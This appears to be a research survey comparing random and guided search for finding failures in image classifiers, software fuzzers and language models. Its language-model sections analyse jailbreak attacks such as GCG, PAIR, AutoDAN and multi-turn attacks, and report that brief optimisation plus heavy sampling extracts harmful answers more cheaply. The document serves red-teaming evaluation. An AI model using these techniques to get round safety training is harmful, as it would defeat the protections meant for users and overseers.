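Gradients can be masked even when a model passes such checks. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objecting that researchers had begun to treat the five warning signs as a sufficient test. Pintor and Carlini (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, proposed six indicators that detect failures in the optimization itself and tried them on more than 15 models.

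Most attacks that don't use gradients still use feedback from the model. *Square Attack* (2019), for example, is a random search guided by the classifier's scores, and it helps to estimate the robustness of models with masked gradients. When an attack like this beats a gradient attack, the result is evidence that the gradient is a poor guide, but not that feedback in general is. Scores can also mislead. Carlini and colleagues found that the gradient-free attacks of the time failed against classifiers with built-in randomness.

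Shortly before GCG appeared, text attacks rarely made chat models produce harmful text, and researchers faced the same question of whether the models were robust or the attacks were weak. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) tested this by using brute force to find prompts that made a model write a particular rare string, then running an attack over the same set of prompts. Since a working prompt was known to exist, an attack that found none had to be too weak. Red-teamers can run the same test on a new optimized attack if brute force can find at least a few failures.

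### Rotations and translations

An attacker can sometimes repair masking. With rotations and translations of images, however, the gradient is correct and still doesn't lead the search to failures. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size in each direction. An attacker therefore chooses only three numbers: the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift.

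The experiment compared three ways of choosing how far to turn and shift each image. A random attack drew ten combinations of angle and shift and kept the one on which the classifier did worst. A gradient attack started from a random combination and took 200 steps in the direction that increased the classifier's loss. A grid search tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 in all. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under each attack, so lower figures mean a more successful attack. In the rows marked "augmented", the classifier had trained on randomly turned and shifted images.

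| Images and training | No attack | 10 random attempts | 200 gradient steps | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), standard | 99.3% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, augmented | 99.5% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), standard | 92.6% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.0% | 79.9% | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs), standard | 76.0% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |
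| ImageNet, augmented | 66.0% | 50.6% | 66.1% | 32.9% |

Ten random attempts lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did in every comparison, and they used less computation. On the standard CIFAR-10 classifier, the random attempts lowered accuracy by 72 points, compared with 30 for the gradient attack, which took about 60 times as much computation. On the augmented ImageNet classifier, the gradient attack had no effect.

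To see why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few images as the angle and shift varied. The plots had many low peaks, and an attack that only moves uphill stops at the first one it reaches. The plots for handwritten digits had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient doesn't show which way to move. The angles that fooled a classifier often lay in several separate ranges, so a random draw could land in a range that a gradient attack starting from a nearby angle would never reach. In contrast, earlier researchers had found that gradient attacks reliably reach a high loss when they make small changes to individual pixels.

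Restarting the gradient attack from several random points would help it. With ten starts, it would include ten random attempts and could hardly do worse than the random attack, but it would need about 600 times as much computation.

Grid search did best, and like the random attack it doesn't use earlier results. It is feasible only because there are three numbers to choose, and trying even five values for each of 150,528 pixel values would take far too many combinations. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search beats gradient attacks on these transformations, and found that a finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly further. Methods that don't use earlier results therefore do well when there are few possible changes or a fair share of them cause failures,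 especially if the loss has many peaks.

### Optimizing the prompt or sampling more answers

Beyer and colleagues, whose estimate of GCG's compute use appeared in the previous section, ran the most direct test of the search signal for language models. They ran five optimized attacks on the first 100 HarmBench requests and stored every intermediate prompt. They then sampled many answers to each prompt and had a judge score each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful), counting scores above 0.5 as successes. These records let them work out what would have happened if an attacker had stopped optimizing earlier and used the saved compute to sample more answers.

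The targets were Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, and a version of Llama 2 7B trained to resume refusing even after it starts to comply. The attacks were GCG, PAIR, REINFORCE-GCG (which adds a judge's scores to GCG's signal), AutoDAN (which recombines handwritten templates), and BEAST (which builds a suffix token by token and keeps the most promising versions). The success rates below are averages over the four models.

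| Attack | Cost of one optimization step, in sampled answers | Success with 1 answer | Success with 50 answers | Were later prompts better than the first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92 | 17% | 47% | Yes, consistently |
| PAIR | 35 | 8% | 24% | Yes, but less so |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 392 | 23% | 55% | Not consistently |
| AutoDAN | 322 | 34% | 51% | Only on Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
| BEAST | 45 | 8% | 22% | Only on Llama 3.1 8B |

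The compute ratios are rough. The operation counts in the paper's appendix imply about 26 for PAIR and 420 for AutoDAN. By either set of figures, an attacker who skips one step can use the saved compute to sample dozens or hundreds of extra answers.

The success rates in the table rise partly because sampling 50 answers takes more computation than sampling one. When Beyer and colleagues held the total number of operations (FLOPs) equal, moving computation from optimization to sampling still raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. Optimizing briefly and sampling 100 to 200 answers matched the harm of the original attacks with the least computation, in some cases about a hundredth of what those attacks used. Sampling all the answers at the end worked about as well as spreading them over the run.

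These operation counts exclude the judge. Without it, sampling 150 answers takes less computation than two GCG steps on Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the judge from the earlier worked example raises the total to the equivalent of about 16 steps, still far fewer than the 250 in a full GCG run.

Sampling more also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Beyer and colleagues labelled 400 flagged answers by hand. They agreed with the judge on only 59% of those from single-answer runs, and on 54% of those from runs in which only one of many answers was flagged. After they corrected for this, GCG's success rate on Gemma with 50 answers fell only from 73% to 70%, because most successful runs had several flagged answers. The correction is hard to check, since their adjusted single-answer rates imply that the judge was right about nearly 80% of flagged answers, not 59%. The correction also assumes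 that the judge's mistakes on the same request are unrelated.

The last column of the table gives the most direct evidence about the search signal. For each step of an attack, the researchers sampled 50 answers to that step's prompt alone and compared the success rate with that of the first prompt. If the signal points towards failures, later prompts should succeed more often. Only GCG's prompts, and to a lesser extent PAIR's, improved consistently. The evidence for PAIR is weak, because in another of their analyses its optimization made no meaningful difference to how often the targets refused or how harmful their answers were when they didn't refuse.

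An attack whose prompts don't improve amounts to repeated sampling that uses far more compute. Its q / p is about 1, while c may be in the dozens or hundreds. But a lack of improvement doesn't always mean that the signal is bad. AutoDAN had little room to improve on Gemma and Llama 3.1 because its starting templates already worked very well on them.

### An agreeing opening and a harmful answer

GCG rewards a prompt for making an agreeing opening more likely, whereas the evaluator wants to know whether the whole answer is harmful. An agreeing answer can be useless, and a model can also give a harmful answer in its own style without the expected opening. The probability of a harmful answer is

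P(harmful) = P(no refusal) × P(harmful | no refusal),

and an agreeing opening is mainly evidence about the first factor.

Beyer and colleagues plotted the judge's scores during GCG runs and found that the answers fell into roughly three groups: refusals, answers that complied but were incomplete or irrelevant, and harmful answers. Refusals became rarer as the attack went on, but the share of non-refusals that were harmful hardly changed, except on the modified Llama 2.

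This limits how much a signal that only reduces refusals can raise the hit rate. Suppose random attempts avoid a refusal 10% of the time, and the answers that aren't refusals are equally likely to be harmful under both attacks. Even removing every refusal would then raise the hit rate only tenfold, so guidance that needs more than ten times the compute per attempt would find fewer failures than random search for the same total compute. If a model refuses all but one in 10,000 random attempts, the limit is a 10,000-fold increase, and such a signal can be very useful.

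The mismatch also inflates reported success. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored GCG's results on AdvBench both by checking for refusal phrases and by asking GPT-4o whether the answer was harmful. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the success rate was 93.3% by the phrase check and 62.6% by GPT-4o's judgment. On Llama 3.2 1B, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%.

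Another version of GCG sometimes accepts a slightly worse suffix to avoid getting stuck. On the Llama model, this raised the success rate measured by checking for refusal phrases to 73.6%, while the rate judged by GPT-4o stayed about the same. The rise is about as large as the variation between runs, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, the change helped the search avoid refusals without helping it get harmful answers.

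In the worst case, the signal leads the search to discard a prompt that works. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) describes attacks on LLaDA, a model that fills in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing one token at a time. Some candidate prompts got past the model's safety training, but the attack didn't keep them because other candidates had a better loss. The researchers then made the attack stop as soon as any candidate succeeded. A random attack that judges every answer wouldn't have missed those successes.

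The evidence that a better objective solves the problem is mixed. REINFORCE-GCG uses a judge's scores, so its signal should reward harm directly. But Beyer and colleagues found that it behaved much like GCG, reducing refusals without making the remaining answers more harmful. This happened even when the attack used the same judge as the final evaluation, and the researchers don't know why.

An objective that ignores harm was more successful. This entropy objective favors prompts that make the model's first token as unpredictable as possible, so that sampled answers vary widely. After five GCG steps on Llama 3.1 8B and 50 sampled answers, it succeeded on 64% of requests, compared with 46% for the usual objective, which targets an agreeing opening. After 250 steps, the rates were 84% and 79%. With only one answer per request, the usual objective did better after 250 steps on all four models.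 Which signal is better therefore depends on how many answers the attacker samples.

### Attacks that take several turns

Conversational attacks use a different search signal, the target's replies. Beyer and colleagues suspect that PAIR and similar attacks succeed mainly because each step samples another answer, and less because the attacker learns to write better prompts. They note similar findings in concurrent work by Yang and colleagues, *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025). If this explanation is right, an evaluator could replace much of the conversation with repeated attempts.

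Two later studies support part of this view. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of adding variety to conversational attacks. XTeaming wrote a list of different strategies in advance and used a new one in each run, while Crescendo kept the same strategy and relied on random sampling to vary the conversations. Crescendo reached a high success rate within a few runs, and XTeaming climbed more gradually to about the same rate. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) found that, on average, about half of the attacker's messages in a successful conversation were enough to reproduce its result, though the attacker may have needed the others to discover which ones worked.

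The evidence favors sampling over a list of named strategies, but neither result shows that the target's replies are useless as a signal. Repeated runs of Crescendo are random restarts of a guided attack, because Crescendo adapts its next message to the target's last reply. *MT-JailBench* gave five attacks the same limits and required three judges to agree. The two attacks that adapt their messages in this way ranked first and second on all four targets. On GPT-5, for example, they succeeded on 25% and 18% of requests, while no other attack exceeded 12%.

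### The case for keeping the optimizer

Defenders of optimized attacks can fairly object that Beyer and colleagues added sampling to optimization and didn't replace one with the other. They list Best-of-N and repeated sampling of the plain request among their methods, with 1,000 attempts each, but the published comparisons cover only the five optimized attacks, all of which start with some optimization or a prepared template. The gain of up to 37 points therefore shows that attackers had been sampling too little, but not whether they would do better without a search signal.

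GCG's signal clearly helped on some models. The table compares prompts after 5 and 250 steps, with 50 sampled answers in each case.

| Model | Success after 5 steps | Success after 250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 44% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to return to refusing | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 7% | 11% |

The number of answers is the same in both columns, so the improvement comes from the prompts. The relative improvement was largest on the modified Llama 2, where brief optimization followed by sampling had almost always failed. That fits the ceiling described above, since reducing refusals can help most on a model that nearly always refuses. The same signal helped very little on the model with circuit breakers.

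By the paper's own ratio, the extra 245 steps took as much compute as about 22,500 further answers per request. Beyer and colleagues never sampled more than 500 answers to a prompt when they looked for the best way to divide a budget. On Gemma and Llama 3.1, where the attack had already succeeded on almost half of the requests after five steps, that many extra answers might well have helped as much as the extra optimization. This is much less certain on the modified Llama 2, and only a run that uses the whole budget for random attempts could settle it.

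## Random and guided testing of software

Few studies of language models use the whole budget for random attempts, but software testers have compared random and guided testing since the 1980s. Testing a program often takes only milliseconds, and a crash can be detected without a judge. The results depend heavily on the kind of guidance.

### Dividing the inputs into groups

In partition testing, a tester divides the possible inputs into groups that should behave alike, then tests at least one input from each. In *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (1984), Duran and Ntafos used simulations to compare this method with drawing inputs at random. Surprisingly, random testing was nearly as likely to find a failure with the same number of tests. They argued that it could be more efficient, since random tests take less work to produce.

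A little algebra shows why the advantage can be so small. Suppose group i holds a share zᵢ of the inputs, a share θᵢ of its inputs fail, and the tester runs one test in each of n groups. Then

P(partition testing finds a failure) = 1 − (1 − θ₁) × (1 − θ₂) × … × (1 − θₙ),

while n random tests find one with probability

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ, where θ = z₁θ₁ + z₂θ₂ + … + zₙθₙ.

If a program has 100 possible inputs, eight of which fail, two random tests will find a failure 15.4% of the time. The rate for partition testing depends on how the tester divides the inputs.

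| Sizes of the two groups | Failing inputs in each | Chance that partition testing finds a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 4 and 4 | 15.4% |
| 50 and 50 | 8 and 0 | 16% |
| 8 and 92 | 8 and 0 | 100% |
| 1 and 99 | 0 and 8 | 8.1% |

In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990), Hamlet and Taylor varied the assumptions of the simulations and found that partition testing had a large advantage only when failures were concentrated in some of the groups. In *Analyzing Partition Testing Strategies* (1991), Weyuker and Jeng proved that partition testing can be better than, worse than or the same as random testing. It is never worse if all groups are the same size and get the same number of tests, but the second row of the table shows that this guarantee may be of little use.

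The third row is the ideal case, in which the groups are drawn around the errors themselves. Fioraldi (2020), in *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants*, describes such groups as very effective but hard to use in practice, since the tester doesn't know where the errors are.

### Spreading tests apart

Adaptive random testing needs less knowledge. It relies on the observation that failing inputs often lie next to each other, in blocks or strips, so an input far from those that have already passed is a better bet than one nearby. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, describe the original version, which repeats three steps:

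1. The program draws a fixed number of candidate inputs at random.
2. It measures the distance from each candidate to the nearest input that it has already tested.
3. It tests the candidate for which this distance is greatest.

Despite its name, the method is undirected until the first failure, because every earlier test has passed and so the outcomes can't change the next choice. It adds to random testing by spreading the tests evenly.

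*A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in early experiments on 12 numerical programs with deliberately inserted errors, adaptive random testing needed up to 50% fewer tests to find the first failure. A 50% reduction corresponds to about twice the hit rate. But the added computation per test keeps growing, because each new candidate must be compared with every earlier test. With k candidates per step, n tests require about kn²/2 distance calculations, or an average of kn/2 per test.

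Suppose there are ten candidates, each distance takes 10 nanoseconds to calculate, each test takes one millisecond, and spreading halves the number of tests.

| Share of inputs that fail | Random testing | Adaptive random testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 tests, 1 second | 500 tests, 0.5 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 million tests, 17 minutes | 500,000 tests, 3.6 hours |

Arcuri and Briand (2011) made this objection with data in *Adaptive Random Testing: An Illusion of Effectiveness?* They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 altered programs. On a small program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. They also criticized earlier studies for relying on simulations or on programs that failed unreasonably often, as in the first row of the table. Even with a small, fixed number of tests,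 where distances are quick to compute, they found that adaptive random testing had only a slight advantage.

The criticism applies to the time spent choosing tests, so it is weaker when tests are slow to run. Chen and colleagues also describe later versions that divide the input space to reduce computation.

### Why coverage feedback beats blind input

Coverage feedback is the most clearly successful kind of guidance. A fuzzer such as AFL changes its starting files at random, runs the program on each result, and keeps any file that reaches new code to change further. In the terms used for attacks on language models, this is random search, which counts as an optimized method.

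Guided testing has the greatest advantage when a program checks its input before running the code being tested. Suppose a program rejects any file that lacks four particular bytes in a certain place. A byte has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that picks those four bytes at random needs 256⁴ tries on average, or about 4.3 billion. At 1,000 tests per second, that takes about 50 days.

Now suppose the program checks one byte after another. Each correct byte makes the program run a little more code, so the fuzzer keeps that file and works on the next byte. It needs about 256 tries per byte, or 1,024 in total, which takes one second. If the positions of the bytes are unknown and the fuzzer changes one random byte at a time in a 1,000-byte file, it needs about a million tries, or 17 minutes. With the positions known, feedback raises the hit rate about four million times, so guided testing would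 still be faster than unguided testing even if each guided test took a million times as long.

This works only if the fuzzer can detect partial progress. Many programs compare all four bytes in one operation, so a file with three correct bytes runs the same code as a file with none. *LIBAFLGO* (Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues, 2025) explains how modern fuzzers get past such checks. The fuzzer records the two values being compared, looks for one of them in the file, and replaces it with the other. A check that would have taken billions of random tries may then take only a few.

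In the FFmpeg tests by Klees and colleagues, AFL without feedback succeeded only when it started from a valid video. Guards probably also explain this result, because a valid video already passes the program's checks.

Random testing can do well on code without such barriers. Furia, Meyer and colleagues (2012), in *The Search for the Laws of Automatic Random Testing*, called the routines of 42 library classes directly with random arguments. The classes included written conditions that each routine should satisfy, so the tool could detect faults that did not cause a crash. In sessions that averaged about 1.9 million tests, it found at least five faults in every class and as many as 163 in one. New faults became rarer as testing went on, and a cubic polynomial in the logarithm of the number of tests was usually the best fit for the total number of faults found. For Java classes, curves that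 level off fit better.

Fioraldi points out that a test has to reach a piece of code to expose a fault there, but that reaching it isn't enough, because the fault may appear only when the variables have particular values. Once a fuzzer guided by coverage has reached all the code it can, it gets no further signal. Rewarding every new combination of values doesn't solve this, since there are far too many. Fioraldi's fuzzer instead learns which relationships between variables usually hold and keeps files that break them. This helped it find faults in some programs.

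### Gradients from a neural network

A program has no useful gradient, because changing one byte can send it down a different branch. Neural program smoothing tries to supply one by training a network to imitate the program. Neuzz, the best-known fuzzer of this kind, works in four steps:

1. It runs AFL for an hour and records which edges (jumps from one block of code to another) each file reaches.
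2. It trains a small neural network to predict those edges from the bytes of the file.
3. It chooses an edge and uses the network's gradient to find the bytes that most affect the prediction.
4. It changes, inserts and deletes bytes at those positions, then runs the program on the results.

Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023), in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, tested Neuzz, a later version called PreFuzz and their improved version, Neuzz++, against three standard fuzzers. They ran each fuzzer on each of 23 programs 30 times, for 24 hours per run. Only Neuzz and its two variants, which use gradients, had a graphics processor.

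AFL reached more code than Neuzz on 20 of the 23 programs, and more than PreFuzz on 18. AFL++, the successor to AFL, reached the most code on 10. It also produced about 7,300 crashes with distinct traces, compared with about 2,800 for Neuzz++, 274 for AFL and fewer than 100 each for Neuzz and PreFuzz. More than half of AFL++'s crashes came from one program, so these totals are a poor measure of the number of bugs.

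Gradients did help on some programs. Neuzz++, which adds gradient-based changes to AFL++, had the highest coverage on two programs. On lcms, a color-management library, Neuzz++ alone found 8.2% of the edges that it or AFL++ reached. On 16 of the 23 programs, though, that share was less than 0.5%.

Nicolae and colleagues attribute the poor results to weak guidance from the network. On the image library libpng, the network predicted almost the same edges for every file. On most programs, its precision was close to the share of edges that an average file reaches, about what random guessing would achieve. The training data also contained only edges that some file had already reached, so the network couldn't guide testing toward new ones.

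They also think earlier studies made gradient fuzzers look better than they are by restarting the program for every file, which slows testing. When they restarted four programs this way, AFL++ lost between 56% and 84% of its coverage, while Neuzz lost less than 10% on three of the four. When each test is slower, guidance takes up a smaller share of the total time, as it does for language models when the target or judge is slow.

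The result is disputed. In *Comment on Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2024), She, Pei and colleagues, who include developers of Neuzz, replied that errors in the new test platform had severely impaired their fuzzer. After correcting the errors, they found that Neuzz performed better than AFL. It is therefore unsettled which of the two is better, but the reply gives less reason to doubt AFL++'s lead, since AFL++ is a much stronger fuzzer than AFL.

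### Distance to a chosen piece of code

Sometimes a tester wants to examine one place in a program, such as a recently changed line. A directed fuzzer estimates how close each input file brings the program's execution to that place, and spends more time altering the files that come closest. AFL++ and similar fuzzers are often called undirected in this literature because they have no such target, but they do use coverage feedback. When AFL++ outperforms a directed fuzzer, the result is therefore evidence for general guidance over specific guidance, and not for blind testing.

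*Directed or Undirected* presents the practical case for directing a fuzzer at specific code. Fuzzers usually need at least 24 hours, which is too long to check every change to a program, so a fuzzer that concentrates on the changed lines ought to be more useful.

Geretto and colleagues tested this idea by rebuilding three directed fuzzers on top of LibAFL, a current undirected fuzzer. They compared these with LibAFL and a fourth directed fuzzer, Beacon. The test covered 40 pairings of a real bug with a program that could reach it, with 16 runs of up to 24 hours for each. They counted the time spent preparing the program, because most directed fuzzers have to analyze and rebuild it for every new destination.

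None of the directed fuzzers did better than LibAFL overall. The best of them, based on the original directed fuzzer AFLGo, was significantly faster than LibAFL on one bug and significantly slower on six. However, LibAFL found three of those six so quickly that a slightly longer build time was enough to make the directed fuzzer slower.

Three bugs in the PDF library poppler show how much the value of the signal can vary within one program. The table gives the median time to find each bug, including preparation. Hawkeye and DAFL are later directed fuzzers that analyze the code more thoroughly.

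| Bug | LibAFL, undirected | AFLGo's method | Hawkeye's method | DAFL's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF010 | 15 minutes | 18 minutes | 68 minutes | 24 hours |
| PDF016 | 2.5 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 62 minutes | 3.6 hours |
| PDF018 | 20 hours | 21 hours | 14 hours | 14 minutes |

DAFL's method found the bug PDF018 in every run, almost as soon as its 14-minute preparation ended, while LibAFL found it in only half of its runs. DAFL's method missed PDF010 in half of its runs. Hawkeye's method took 61 minutes to prepare for PDF016 and then about one minute to find it, so a study that timed only the fuzzing would have ranked Hawkeye's method first.

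The choice of bugs may have favored LibAFL. Geretto and colleagues kept only bugs that LibAFL had found in at least one of ten week-long runs, reasoning that directing a fuzzer changes the order in which it explores code but not what it can eventually reach. A directed fuzzer might still find within a day a bug that LibAFL misses for a week, and this rule would have excluded that bug.

One reason for the weak results is that an input can be close to a bug without being likely to trigger it. *An Empirical Study on the Distance Metric in Guiding Directed Grey-box Fuzzing* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared several distance measures on six known vulnerabilities and found little difference between them. On average, new files came only 13% closer to the destination than the files they were made from. The random changes limited progress, and a better distance measure can do little about that.

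Other studies report large gains for direction:

- Zhang (2024), in *Prospector*, reports finding bugs 176.3 times as fast as AFL++ on 24 programs, using every place where an error detector might raise an alarm as a destination.
- *One Fuzz Doesn't Fit All* describes SieveFuzz, which stops a run as soon as it can no longer reach the destination. Across nine benchmarks, it triggered bugs 47% more consistently on average.
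- *Beyond Imprecise Distance Metrics* (2025) has a language model predict the chain of function calls that leads to a vulnerability. On 41 known vulnerabilities, the resulting fuzzer was between 2.13 and 3.14 times as fast as the fuzzers it was compared with.

A few bugs can dominate an average speed-up. Zhang found that Prospector was the fastest on 33 of 64 bugs in the programs with the most destinations, a much smaller lead than a factor of 176 suggests. The undirected fuzzers in the third study include AFL, the kind of old baseline that Geretto and colleagues blame for "imaginary" improvements. Still, predicted function calls carry information that distance leaves out, so the failure of earlier signals is weak evidence against using them.

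Even among directed fuzzers, the ranking can reverse depending on which crashes count. In *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran each of five directed fuzzers 160 times on each of 12 bugs. For one bug, they counted a crash only if the developers' repair prevented it. With an incomplete repair, AFLGo succeeded in 16 runs and DAFL in 63. With the complete repair, AFLGo succeeded in 158 and DAFL in 71.

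### Learned search for driving failures

Reinforcement learning lets a tester learn from the effects of its own actions. Haq and colleagues (2023) used it to test a self-driving system in a simulator. Their program, MORLOT, controlled the car in front, a pedestrian and the weather, and received a reward for bringing the system closer to breaking one of six rules, such as staying in its lane. In their experiments, MORLOT performed better than a tester that chose actions at random.

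*Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated the MORLOT experiment and found that a default setting had put the random tester at a disadvantage. The software ignored the simulator's collision sensors and inferred collisions from the distances between objects. In most collisions, the recorded distance came close to zero without reaching it, so the software didn't count those the random tester caused. MORLOT's code corrected the distance whenever a collision occurred, so its collisions were counted.

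The table gives the average number of violations in four hours, over 20 runs on each route.

| Route | MORLOT | Random actions, with sensors | Random actions, without sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the sensors on, random actions did as well as MORLOT, and the apparent benefit of learning had come from unequal judging.

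Giamattei and colleagues then redesigned the learner. MORLOT had pursued several goals at once, some of which gave conflicting or useless feedback, and it had divided continuous quantities such as speed into coarse steps. The new version was rewarded for a single goal and used a neural network that could handle continuous values. It learned an effective strategy in most scenarios and significantly outperformed random testing, which MORLOT had only matched.

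### Bugs that fuzzers missed for years

AI systems that read source code provide the strongest recent evidence for guided testing. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the vulnerability.

FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The number 65,535 marks a part that doesn't belong to any slice yet. Ordinary videos have few slices per frame, but a frame with 65,536 slices has one numbered 65,535. The program can't distinguish that slice's number from the marker, and it writes outside its allocated memory. Coverage feedback doesn't steer a fuzzer toward adding more slices, because the thousandth slice runs the same code as the tenth. Someone reading the code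 who notices the marker can work out how many slices are needed.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had also found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, some of them in projects that fuzzers had tested for years. Google's Big Sleep team compared AI with fuzzing more directly in 2024. After its AI system found a bug in the database program SQLite, the team tried to find the same bug with AFL and failed after 150 hours of processor time.

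These reports show that reading code can find bugs that a fuzzer would be very unlikely to hit, but they don't show which method finds more bugs for the same money. Years of fuzzing had already removed the bugs that fuzzers find easily, so the remaining ones were bound to be hard for fuzzers. The developers also chose which successes to describe, and 150 hours is a short campaign for software that fuzzers test continuously.

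### What carries over to language models

Most jailbreaks have no close equivalent to the four-byte check. A program that requires four particular bytes rejects everything else, but a model may comply with many wordings of a harmful request. If random edits succeed 1% of the time, a perfect guided attack can raise the hit rate at most a hundredfold, compared with four million-fold for the guarded file. A model trained to misbehave when a prompt contains a secret phrase would be an exception, since random edits to ordinary requests would almost never produce the phrase.

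Code coverage gives little guidance for attacks on language models. Most models perform the same operations on every token, so the list of code that ran looks much the same for a refusal and a harmful answer. An attack needs another measure of partial progress. GCG uses the probability of an agreeing opening, which can rise long before the model complies. GPTFuzzer adds a template to its pool only after a success, so it resembles a fuzzer that gets no feedback until it has guessed every byte of a four-byte value.

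GCG's signal has a weakness similar to that of coverage, because an attack can avoid a refusal without producing a harmful answer, just as a test can reach faulty code without causing a crash.

Speed also affects the balance between random and guided testing. A fuzzer can run a small program thousands of times in the few seconds a large model takes to write an answer. An attack on a language model can therefore do much more calculation per attempt without slowing the testing much, unless, like GCG, it uses the target itself for that calculation.

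Reading the code is the hardest kind of guidance to transfer from software testing to testing models. The FFmpeg bug was visible in a few lines that a person or an AI system could follow, but a model's tendency to refuse is spread over billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. The software around the model, including its filters and connections to other tools, is ordinary code, so an attacker who can read it has the same advantage as in FFmpeg.

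## How success grows with repeated attempts

In the library tests by Furia and colleagues, new faults became rarer the longer random testing went on. Random attacks on language models slow down similarly, because the easy requests succeed first and leave the hard ones for later attempts. How much they slow down determines whether random attempts ever overtake a guided attack that started with a higher success rate.

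### From one request to a whole list

If a request has a hit rate of p, the probability that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᴺ. For n requests with hit rates p₁ to pₙ, the expected success rate is the average of their chances of breaking:

ASR@N = [(1 − (1 − p₁)ᴺ) + … + (1 − (1 − pₙ)ᴺ)] / n.

If every request has the same hit rate, the success rate approaches 100% exponentially. At a 5% hit rate, each attempt breaks on average one in twenty of the unbroken requests, so 10% remain unbroken after 45 attempts and 1% after 90.

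If hit rates differ between requests but still average 5%, the success rate after two or more attempts is always lower than if they were all 5%. This is because later attempts add nothing for requests that have already succeeded, which tend to be those with high hit rates, while requests with very low hit rates can fail thousands of times. The last column of the table models the hit rates with a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. With α = 0.5 and β = 9.5, a third of the requests have hit rates below 1%.

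| Attempts per request | Success rate if every hit rate is 5% | Success rate if hit rates vary around 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 31% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 97% |

In the last column, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts cuts the unbroken share from 29% to 3%, roughly a tenth of what it was. This is close to a power law, in which every tenfold increase in attempts divides the unbroken share by the same number.

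The formula applies only when attempts are independent and each request keeps the same hit rate throughout. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this excludes attacks that learn from earlier answers. To find out how such an attack improves with more attempts, an evaluator has to run it.

### When random attempts overtake a guided attack

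Suppose a guided attack breaks 60% of requests on its first attempt and never breaks the others, while random attempts succeed 5% of the time on every request. The random attack is ahead when

1 − 0.95ᴺ > 0.6, or N > ln 0.4 / ln 0.95 ≈ 17.9.

It has broken 58.2% of requests on average after 17 attempts and 60.3% after 18, so it leads from the 18th attempt.

The crossing point moves if the hit rates differ between requests. The random attack's average hit rate is 5% in every row of the next table.

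| Hit rates of the random attack | Random leads from | Highest success rate it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 5% on every request | attempt 18 | 100% |
| 7.1% on 70% of requests, zero on the rest | attempt 27 | 70% |
| 9% on half of the requests, 1% on the other half | attempt 30 | 100% |
| The Beta distribution used above | attempt 49 | 100% |
| 10% on half of the requests, zero on the other half | never | 50% |

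An evaluator can't predict from the average hit rate alone whether the random attack will catch up with the guided one. If random edits never work on 40% or more of the requests, the random attack can't overtake this guided attack, however many attempts it gets. It may also never take the lead if restarting the guided attack from a new random point lets it succeed on more requests, because the guided attack's success rate would then rise too.

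### A straight line through the results

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate of random edits closely follows

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

which is a straight line with slope −b when both axes are logarithmic. Once the success rate is near 100%, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the unbroken share, so the equation describes a power law for that share.

We can do a simple check with their published success rates for text. The table compares the measured rate at 10,000 attempts with the rate we get by calculating b from the rates at 100 and 1,000 attempts and extending the line.

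| Model | b, from 100 to 1,000 attempts | b, from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts | Extended to 10,000 | Measured at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.44 | 0.49 | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.40 | 0.32 | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.39 | 88.3% | 88.7% |
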